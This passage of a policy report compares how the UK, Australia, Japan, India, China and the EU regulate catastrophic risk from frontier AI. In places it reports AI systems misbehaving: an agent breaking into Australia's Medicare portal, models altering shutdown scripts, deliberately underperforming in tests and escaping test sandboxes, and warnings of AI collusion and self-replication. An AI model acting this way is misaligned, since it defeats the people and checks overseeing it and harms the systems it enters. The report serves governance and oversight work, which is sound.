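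*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government declined to support the ban but was exploring narrower measures on national security. Parliament scheduled the next debate on the bill for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the bill as unlikely to progress much further, because bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government backing.

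### What ministers offered in the autumn

Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the government had two months to answer the committee's 20 recommendations. On 12 October, a month before the deadline, Narayan announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords. The amendments would address loss of control and the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. He also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

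Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She pointed out in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that incident reporting might apply only to the victims, such as operators of essential services. If so, a power company would have to report that an AI agent had broken into its network, but the developer would not have to report a failed attempt. Officials would not hear about many near misses that could warn them of a larger accident.

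Some peers wanted the same bill to go further. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience. The government was rejecting a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Amending the cyber bill would be quicker than passing a new AI act, but the bill is an awkward place for rules on biological weapons.

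On 18 November, the Commons business committee made the fullest case for regulating frontier developers. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of risk thresholds, of independent checks on safety claims, of controls on models that companies use only internally, and of a power to stop deployment. It recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, along with targeted rules and an international convention. It argued that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept.

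AISI soon gave a more urgent assessment. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models. They believed, though with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

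Burnham published the letter on 30 November and asked other countries to agree to four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, and his government had just set aside another £500 million for a package that includes frontier testing and cyber defence. The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), commits the government to passing the cyber bill but doesn't mention a frontier AI bill. Burnham "asked" the companies to cooperate on transparency and independent evaluation.

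*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) is a transcript of an exchange between the prime minister and Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the leading developers, and that some people in the industry were themselves worried and wanted governments to intervene. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies. Under present law, the companies would decide whether to let these experts in and what the experts could publish.

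## Australia, Japan and India: national strategies that rely on guidance

Australia, Japan and India import most of the frontier models they use. Each government has published advice on developing AI responsibly, but by early December 2026 none had a law requiring frontier developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Australia announced in November that it would write one, less than a year after deciding against mandatory rules.

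### What national AI documents mention

The British government discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its 2021 strategy, but the term is rare in other official texts. *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) examined official AI documents from the European Union and 11 countries: Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. It did not find the term AGI in any of them.

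The team also measured how often ten keywords, including "risk", "safe", "privacy" and "ethic", appeared in each country's documents. "Risk" made up about nine of every thousand words in the Australian texts, but just over two in the Indian and Japanese ones. "Safe" made up almost seven per thousand in Australia, about one in India and less than one in Japan.

Counting how often officials used a word doesn't show what they were worried about. "Risk" can refer to a leaked address or an engineered pandemic, and none of the ten keywords separates the two. The absence of the term "AGI" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a government can discuss uncontrollable AI without using the term, as India's did later in 2025. The British strategy does use it, so the result must also depend on which documents the team chose. Koundouri and colleagues suggest that lawmakers either think existing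 laws will be adequate or intend to wait until somebody has built AGI. They concede that the lack of a consistent definition of AGI makes it hard to judge whether current policies address it.

In a larger study, *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the text of 56 countries' latest national AI strategies on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They then grouped countries with similar profiles. Australia fell into a growth-oriented group with the United States, Britain and Brazil, while India and Japan fell into a group with China that gives more weight to the economy and public services.

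None of the eight themes is safety or large-scale harm, so a strategy that addressed mass casualties could have the same profile as one that ignored them. Antoine and Chalmers also warn that a country's position depends on which document is used to represent it. Their study is useful mainly for showing what governments want from AI. Finding out what a government expects of developers requires reading its documents one by one.

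### Australia: mandatory rules proposed, dropped and proposed again

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and published voluntary ones for companies to use in the meantime. The proposal also covered general-purpose models, according to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025). It could therefore have applied to frontier developers as well as the hospitals and employers that use their products. Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations* (2025) reported that officials were still consulting in February 2025 on what should count as high-risk and how to turn the guardrails into law.

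The Australian government changed course on 2 December 2025, when it released a National AI Plan with no separate AI act and no mandatory guardrails. Law firms and journalists differed on how final the decision on guardrails was. Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?* described them as officially abandoned, while Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote that the government had paused work on them.

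In the plan, the government promised that "established laws remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks", as quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. "AI-related risks" covers both a biased recruitment tool and a model that could help someone make a weapon, and the plan placed no new legal duty on the developer of either. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* lists the existing laws that would apply, on privacy, consumer protection, copyright, work, online safety and particular sectors. These laws give regulators considerable power over a company that mistreats its customers or staff, but they were not written to make a developer test a model for dangerous capabilities.

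The government appears to have made the change mainly to encourage investment. It wanted to attract data centres, build a local software industry and make Australia a computing hub for the Indo-Pacific. The law firm MinterEllison thought the light rules were designed to speed up investment and innovation, and Johnson wrote that ministers had given business what it wanted.

Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the government's decision to look for gaps in existing law before writing new law, because AI has so many different uses. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, disagreed in IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. She likened the approach to using road rules to regulate drones, because AI agents carry out tasks as well as producing text. Both have a point. Looking for gaps is a sensible start, but it protects nobody until Parliament fills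 them, and the government had just dropped its most developed proposal for doing so.

The plan's main new institution was an AI Safety Institute, which would monitor, test and share information on AI's capabilities, risks and harms. Ministers set aside A$29.9 million (US$19.5 million) to establish it in early 2026, according to MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025). The institute would advise existing regulators but have no statutory powers. It was still recruiting staff in March, when Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) noted in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* that the government had also scrapped its proposed advisory body of AI experts.

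Australia's reliance on existing law met its first serious difficulty after an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare data portal in June 2026. The government could not point to a law that clearly applied. Government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law, according to an ABC report cited in The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. No court has considered the question. The federal police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

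On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and three other ministers announced that they would legislate after all. The rules would cover "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia", according to the joint statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The companies would have to "identify and manage serious risks associated with their models", which is much closer to a duty on catastrophic risk than anything in the 2025 plan. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties, each of which leaves an important decision to the drafters.

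| Proposed duty | A question for the drafters |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment | How capable an attacker must the controls be able to stop? |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Who decides how much risk is acceptable? |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Must it happen before release, and what follows a bad result? |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | How many hours or days does a company have? |
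| Maintain and publish a safety and security framework | Can the regulator reject a weak one? |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | How quickly must a company comply? |

If Parliament passes these duties, Australia will move from guidance to co-regulation. None of the six duties requires a company to wait for approval before releasing a model, so Australia will not have a licensing system. The law firm Piper Alderman noted that the government had not published a draft bill, a starting date or thresholds for deciding which companies the rules would cover.

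The government has also accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the Medicare incident, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that a company could commit this offence if a model it developed did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors could therefore focus on the company's precautions without having to argue about what the model intended. The offence would help prevent a catastrophe only if the threat of prosecution made companies more careful.

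Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence has suggested how the duties could work. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the 46 recommendations in its final report. The committee wants evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access" to systems and activities. It also wants to bar regulators from imposing penalties on the basis of the reports that companies must file, though a regulator could still investigate independently and punish what it found. This should make companies less afraid to report near misses, but a regulator with few investigators may learn of serious misconduct and be unable to act on it.

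The proposals depend on people who can examine a frontier model. Officials told reporters that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, a large addition to its work when it was still hiring in March. The committee recommended more funding for the institute. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked where the qualified people were in the plan and how anyone would know they could do the job.

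### Japan: a duty to cooperate without a penalty

Unlike Australia and India, Japan has an AI law, but it mainly promotes the technology. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it in 2025 to help the country keep its ability to develop AI and compete internationally. The official English text is in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025).

Article 3 contains the act's main statement about danger. AI that people develop or use for wrong purposes or by inappropriate methods could "possibly facilitate use for crimes, leak of personal information, copyright infringement", and other harm to citizens' daily lives and rights. This list could cover a biological attack as a crime, but it does not mention mass death or loss of control. National security appears elsewhere in the article as a reason AI is an important technology for Japan to have.

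Article 7 sets out the matching duty on companies and applies to anyone who develops or provides AI products or uses AI in business. They should try to become more efficient and create new industries by actively using AI. They also "must cooperate with the measures implemented by the national government" and by local governments, and only this second duty could require them to be careful with AI.

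The act doesn't define "cooperate", so what the duty requires depends on what the government does, including the guidelines it issues under article 13 on the appropriate development and use of AI. If those guidelines recommended that developers test whether their models can help with cyberattacks, a developer that refused would arguably be failing to cooperate. But Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) interprets the responsibilities in article 7 as non-binding. The act contains no penalty for a company that ignores the duty, although the wording sounds compulsory.

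Japan's powers of inquiry are similarly mild. Under article 16, the government must collect information on AI, analyse cases in which improper development or use has violated citizens' rights and interests, and give companies guidance and advice. Article 25 allows the AI Strategic Headquarters to request documents and explanations from public bodies. It can also ask anyone else, including a company, for "necessary cooperation" if it finds this particularly necessary. The act gives officials no power to enter a company's offices, demand its test results or suspend a model.

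Japan's government can also use publicity. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* explains that officials may advise a company that breaches its obligations and disclose relevant information publicly. Koundouri and colleagues call this "name and shame". A company that sells to Japanese banks and ministries might take this threat seriously. It would matter less to a foreign developer with few Japanese customers, or to one that had already decided a delay would hurt it more than bad publicity.

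Japan deliberately left out fines. In an interim report in February 2025, the government's expert advisers argued that too much regulation could keep the country from enjoying AI's benefits. The official Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion* gives the aim of making Japan the friendliest country in which to develop and use AI. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers can still face prosecution under ordinary law, but there is a gap earlier, when a developer decides whether its model is safe enough to release.

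The AI Basic Plan does not fill that gap by itself, because it directs the government's own work. Article 18 requires the government to set out in the plan its basic policy for promoting AI and the measures it should take. A developer's duty is still to cooperate with whatever measures follow. The Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and which includes every other minister, drafts the plan for the cabinet to approve.

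Most of the detail is in voluntary documents. Law.asia reports that the headquarters issued its guidelines under article 13 in December 2025. Two ministries also publish AI Guidelines for Business, which give separate advice to developers, providers and business users. They released version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that compared the versions, found that most of the changes clarified terms rather than adding obligations.

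Government purchasing may affect developers more than the act does. Law.asia describes rules from May 2025 that give every ministry a chief AI officer and a checklist for assessing suppliers' governance, data handling, output quality and risk management. A company that does badly could lose a contract. However, ministries assess the products they are buying, so the checklist would not necessarily cover a more dangerous model that the same company keeps for its own use.

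The government could tighten the act later. A supplementary provision requires it to review the act in light of international trends and other changes, and to take any necessary measures. The provision sets no date or trigger for the review.

### India: loss of control on the list, but not in the advice to companies

India's government released its *AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, wrote them after an earlier draft received more than 2,500 submissions. The committee listed six kinds of risk: malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risk, loss of control and threats to national security.

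The gravest of India's six risk categories is probably "Loss of control over AI systems, which could disrupt public order and safety". The Japanese act leaves this danger out, though "disrupt" understates what could follow. In a passage on future risks, the committee went further and warned that advanced systems might collaborate through secret protocols, making security problems worse. Its examples of national security risk include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons, but the six categories do not mention biological or chemical weapons.

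The *India AI Governance Guidelines* use "systemic risk" to mean disruption to the chain of companies that supply AI, caused by market concentration, political instability or changes in regulation. The term therefore partly covers damage that new regulation could do to the industry, whereas EU law uses it as a reason to regulate the most capable models.

The committee's main recommendation for addressing loss of control is human oversight, meaning that people should be able to review or override an AI system at critical decision points before it causes harm. For systems that act too quickly for this, such as those used in high-speed trading, the committee suggests automatic checks and circuit breakers that halt the system. It also recommends testing systems regularly and keeping records of what they have done, especially in critical sectors.

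These are good precautions for a bank or a power company that uses AI. They are less suited to a frontier developer whose model might evade control during training, before any customer has put a person in charge of its decisions. The committee did recommend that the government "require" human oversight, particularly for critical infrastructure, but its separate guidelines for industry do not mention loss of control. They ask anyone who develops or deploys AI in India to do the following:

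- comply with Indian law and show regulators that they do so
- adopt voluntary principles, codes and standards on matters such as privacy, security and fairness
- let people report harm and resolve their complaints within a reasonable time
- publish reports on the risk of harm in India, or give sensitive ones to regulators in confidence
- explore technical ways of reducing risk, such as automated checks for bias

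The fourth item comes closest to a duty on catastrophic risk. A developer could use such a report to tell Indian officials in confidence that its model might help someone attack a power grid. But the guidelines set no minimum list of dangers to assess, so the developer could write about language errors and deepfakes instead.

To persuade companies to follow the advice, the committee proposed rewards such as public certification, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products with some legal protection. It also suggested a national database where companies could report AI incidents without fear of penalties. Like the Australian committee's limit on the use of reports, this protection would encourage honesty. But reporting in India would be voluntary, so a company could still withhold an incident to avoid embarrassment.

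India's AI Safety Institute would test systems, draft standards and advise regulators. Sector regulators, such as the central bank, would still handle enforcement. The guidelines warn those regulators against mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary".

Amlan Mohanty, one of the lead authors, told DW that the Indian approach favours "self-regulation and voluntary measures" and gives developers more freedom to innovate than the EU does. CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras, says one benefit of industry-led compliance is a lighter burden on government agencies. It does not recommend self-regulation for every use of AI, though, and says officials should first classify uses by factors including possible loss of control and threats to public safety.

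The government has sometimes made the guidelines sound stricter than they are. In December 2025 Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, told the upper house of parliament that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", according to Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). The guidelines are recommendations and cannot forbid a deployment, though existing laws may.

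The committee concluded that a separate AI law was not needed "given the current assessment of risks". It expected that regulators might make some voluntary measures compulsory "as the industry matures", and it put new laws for emerging risks in the long-term part of its action plan. Industry maturity is a poor trigger for rules on catastrophic risk, because a model can become dangerous while the industry is still young. The committee also wanted to base India's risk assessments on evidence of actual harm and told regulators to give priority to "real and present" harm. That approach works for fraud and deepfakes, which produce many cases to study, but a country needs to decide how to prevent engineered pandemics before any occur.

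India's actions in 2026 fit these priorities. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary from February, lists new binding rules on deepfakes and other AI-generated content, with shorter deadlines for taking it down. In the same summary, the committee "further recommends" oversight to prevent loss of control in critical sectors.

### What a country that imports frontier models can demand

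A government without major developers on its territory can still set conditions for doing business there. The Australian proposal does this, and it would cover a company's development work as well as the finished product, even though most development happens abroad. An Australian regulator could not easily search an office in San Francisco, but it could fine a company that wanted to keep its Australian customers and contracts. It would have much less influence over a developer that had no business in the country and put its model's weights online.

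Inspecting models is harder than fining companies. The Australian committee suggested that companies training models overseas could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. If British testers had already examined a model, Australia could accept their results so that its own small institute wouldn't have to repeat the work. This would require testers to be free to share their findings and to keep the access that the US government blocked for part of 2026.

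Data centres give countries that import AI another source of influence. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships with planned data centres that would be among Australia's largest, and that these were still waiting for government clearance when the Medicare breach became public. Policy experts told the outlet that planners might now give more weight to whether a company benefits the community. But Australia had made data centres central to its 2025 plan, and a government that wants the investment may be reluctant to use this influence.

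Importing countries also fear losing access to the best models, either because a company withdraws to avoid expensive rules or because the US government cuts foreigners off, as it did in June 2026. A company is probably less likely to leave if the importing country asks for what developers already do elsewhere. California and the EU already require safety frameworks, so an Australian rule that accepted the same document would require little extra work. Requiring a special Australian version of each model would be far more likely to cause delay.

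Australia's copyright policy suggests that AI companies tolerate some rules they dislike. The government refused to let OpenAI and Anthropic train models on Australian work without negotiating licences, yet both companies continued to pursue data centres there. This is only one case, and developers may object less to paying for training data than to giving outsiders access to an unreleased model.

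Relations with the United States may be a greater worry. The Trump administration had already objected to Australia's social media ban for under-16s and its levies on platforms that carry news, and had called planned online safety rules censorship. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told TimesLIVE that Australian ministers either did not expect an American backlash over AI or had decided public concern at home mattered more.

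## China: how its rules treat catastrophic risk

China leaves less to AI companies than Western countries do on political content, since a Chinese chatbot needs official clearance before the public can use it. The difference is much smaller on catastrophic risk. Chinese officials have described the risks of weapons and loss of control in more detail than most governments have, but mainly in guidance without legal force.

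### Approval before launch

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), brought its Interim Measures on generative AI services into force in August 2023. The measures apply to services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Providers must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They must show that each model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable.

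TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, set out the details in April 2025. A provider first documents that its training data comply with the rules, that its staff labelled the data properly and that it has a plan for monitoring the model in use. It then tests the model for 31 risks concerning content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. The standard is officially "recommended", but Zhang and colleagues describe both the documentation and the testing as mandatory before launch.

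Other binding rules also deal mostly with what users see. In 2026, officials stepped up enforcement of the duty to label AI-generated content, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), and rules on human-like AI services took effect that July. Sheehan and Singer write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that the main reason for China's binding AI rules up to that point was to control politically sensitive content.

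This system is close to licensing, and it gives Chinese regulators a power that the British and American testing institutes lack. But they use it mainly for purposes other than preventing catastrophes. A model that gave expert help with pathogens could apparently pass if it met the requirements on content, fairness and reliability. The registration duty also applies only to public services, so it would not cover a model that a developer used only internally.

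### The safety governance frameworks

TC260 addresses catastrophic risk in its AI Safety Governance Framework, first published with China's computer emergency response centre in September 2024. The first version said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Tribune. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added that this could follow a sudden leap in the system's intelligence.

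Version 2.0 also warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical ...", according to Sheehan and Singer. Here "loss of control" refers to the spread of dangerous knowledge, although elsewhere it refers to a model escaping its operators. The concern is that terrorists could get this knowledge from models that look up documents while answering. Version 2.0 recommends that developers keep sensitive material on such weapons out of the training data. That would limit what a model learns in training, but it would do little about documents the model can look up.

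To keep models under control, the drafters wanted people to make the final decision at critical stages. They also suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a switch would not stop downloaded copies of a model, and many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. The drafters acknowledged that criminals could turn open models into malicious ones, but they proposed only to better assess how flaws spread from one model to others built on it.

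Version 2.0 of the framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer think it is aimed mainly at Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, although its drafters also published an English translation. The CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the framework's risk-grading system into a formal standard. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, but expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster.

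TC260 published the next version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, on 14 September 2026. In the preface, TC260 says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and asks whether it could develop beyond people's ability to predict and control it. It describes reported cases in which models altered shutdown scripts, deliberately underperformed in tests, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also criticises both closed and open release, because outsiders can hardly check the safeguards on a closed model and users can remove those on an open one.

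On catastrophic risk, the drafters promise only to study principles that people could agree on. They also call promoting AI innovation the first priority. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article by the Chinese state broadcaster CNR, says that the government regulates while companies bear the main responsibility and must build safety into every step from design to retirement. An official researcher quoted in the article described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

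This division of labour closely resembles the one in the White House Accord, which six American companies signed two weeks later. Both start from the company's own controls and add an outside check. Only the Chinese version also gives regulators a role. Neither document sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop.

### Emergency plans and company pledges

Chinese leaders have also begun to treat AI as a possible cause of national emergencies. In February 2025 they listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in the National Emergency Response Plan. That April, President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Zhang and colleagues take the listing as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes. This is plausible, though the listing does not show how large an accident the planners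 had in mind.

In September 2025 TC260 published advisory emergency guidelines for providers of generative AI. The guidelines follow the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. A provider should prepare plans, monitor its model's inputs and outputs, act quickly when something goes wrong, and review its performance afterwards. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover many problems, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

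Companies have also made promises. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments of the state-backed AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them, attack them to find weaknesses, and fix any faults. In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to an AI safety institute, convened a session that updated the text. Five more companies signed, and the signatories added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields". That phrase may refer to weapons, but a company could read it more narrowly.

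There is little public evidence that companies have kept these promises. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but did not release the findings. None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the framework they promised.

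The most detailed Chinese model for such a framework came from outside the main companies. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as an example for developers to adopt. It uses two kinds of threshold for cyberattack, biological threats and loss of control. A model that approaches a "yellow line", the early warning, needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. Crossing a "red line", which marks unacceptable risk, can lead to limits on further development or release.

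One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". To judge how close its model is to this red line, a developer would estimate the model's abilities before training, based on how earlier models improved with more computing power. It would then test the model's biological knowledge and laboratory skills before release, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The tests are the weak point, since Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge became inconclusive as its models improved.

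### The proposal to require frontier safety policies

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, want regulators to mandate such frameworks, which they call frontier safety policies. They say Chinese rules require assessments before launch and reports of incidents, but do little to make developers notice catastrophic dangers while building a model or decide in advance how to respond.

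Their remedy is to add two conditions to the existing registration system:

- A provider's file would have to include a frontier safety policy. It would name several capability thresholds that the current model has not reached and the safeguards that the provider will add at each one.
- The security assessment would have to include tests for catastrophic risk. Regulators could, for example, require developers to run the Shanghai laboratory's tests on every new frontier model and report the results.

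Regulators could let each developer choose its thresholds, as California does, or set them and prescribe the safeguards.

The argument is based on China's own emergency system, in which prevention and early warning have to be in place before an accident happens. Thresholds with planned safeguards would help prevent accidents, and repeated tests would give early warning, as seismic monitoring does for earthquakes. Regulators could require both without a new institution, because providers already have to register.

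Much of the evidence is precedent. In a February 2024 draft of its security requirements, TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks and mentioned self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. In 2025, a government-affiliated institute tested 15 code-writing models from three Chinese developers and rated two as high risk, partly because of how often they could help non-professionals produce complete attack code. The EU, California and New York had already put similar policies in their rules. Zhang and colleagues also cite Anthropic's withdrawal of its general promise to pause as a reason to prefer legal duties to voluntary commitments.

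Zhang and colleagues also cite OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. The national computer emergency centre warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. Zhang and colleagues concede that the case falls far short of a catastrophe. Still, it shows that Chinese officials can respond quickly to an agent's behaviour, at least in organisations that the state controls.

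These precedents are good evidence that the proposal would suit Chinese administration, but much weaker evidence that frontier safety policies prevent disasters. Whether they do depends, as Zhang and colleagues say, on good tests, sensible thresholds and companies that keep their word. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one, so regulators might struggle to recognise a poor policy. A check at registration also comes shortly before public launch, which is too late if a model attacks outside systems during training or testing. The policy would have to bind the developer from an earlier stage, and someone would have to check that the developer followed it.

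### New rules and drafts in 2026

Officials moved closer to binding rules on loss of control in 2026. In May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The policy called on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Reuters called the text both a policy and a set of rules, which leaves its legal force unclear. But China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, said the standard would be the world's first of its kind.

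A broader law may follow. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, said the agency was speeding up legislation and would develop safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, a Vietnamese report on his remarks, adds that developers would have to strengthen risk management and disclose safety hazards, incidents and vulnerabilities. They would also get transition periods and room to experiment. A month later China still had no dedicated national AI law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026).

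Until such a law passes, courts apply general liability rules. In opinions issued on 7 September, the Supreme People's Court told judges to hold AI companies liable only when they are at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. It also told judges to consider the scale of the risk and which precautions were technically feasible. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises that documented safeguards will strengthen a company's defence. Fault-based liability therefore gives developers a reason to take precautions and keep records.

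The most specific thresholds are in draft export rules that two ministries proposed on 16 October. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban the export of AI that is highly successful at running malicious code, escaping test environments or copying itself. Developers would need a licence to export other frontier models. Colville says a model would count as a frontier model if it had at least two trillion parameters (the learned numbers inside it), used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (Straits Times, 2026) describes the size criterion more narrowly, as applying to models trained on data that China considers important to security or the economy.

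The Commerce Ministry said it wanted its draft export controls to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. The draft uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as President Biden's 2023 reporting rule, to help decide which models would need permission to leave the country. The controls would not stop a developer from using a model with dangerous hacking skills in China. They also would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and other open-source exports could receive automatic licences. Under the draft, companies must already register exports of the listed technologies while the ministries decide on the final text, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

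### What outsiders cannot see

Published rules may be a poor guide to how much Chinese officials control developers. In 2023 companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, then released several major products once the rules took effect. Reuters treats this as proof that China can hold back a technology when officials think governance has fallen behind, but it does not show whether officials told the companies to wait or the companies thought waiting was prudent.

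The same uncertainty applies to catastrophic risk. An official could ask about biological weapons during a security assessment, or privately tell a developer to withhold a model, without any public record. The Chinese government is at once regulator, investor, supplier and customer of AI companies, according to legal research cited by Zhang and colleagues. A company that depends on the state in several of these ways may follow advice that it could legally ignore, so TC260's guidance might constrain developers more than its legal status suggests. Alternatively, officials who want rapid growth may rarely press developers to follow it.

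American officials also use informal pressure, but outsiders could follow the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models because the company published its objections. A similar dispute in China might not become public, so the lack of known cases in which Chinese officials stopped a model because of catastrophic risk is weak evidence that none has occurred. Comparing the two countries' written duties is safer than comparing what their officials do in practice.

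Open weights allow one independent check, since foreign testers can examine a Chinese model without its developer's permission. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited by Reuters. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, so the public does not know whether the company had found the same behaviour before release or told Chinese regulators about it.

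## The European Union and three US states: laws that require companies to manage their own risk

Chinese regulators check a chatbot before launch but hardly look for catastrophic dangers. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois instead require developers to look for such dangers, but don't require an official to approve a model before its release. The developer still sets the thresholds, tests the model and decides when to launch it. It must also write down its policy, follow it, report certain events and, in Illinois, hire an outsider to check.

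### The EU's duties for the largest models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with systemic risk, and article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the three American laws, so the EU's rules can cover models that the state laws do not. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may add models below the threshold.

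Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four further duties:

- test it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks on its safeguards, and document the results
- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU from developing, selling or using it
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
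- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

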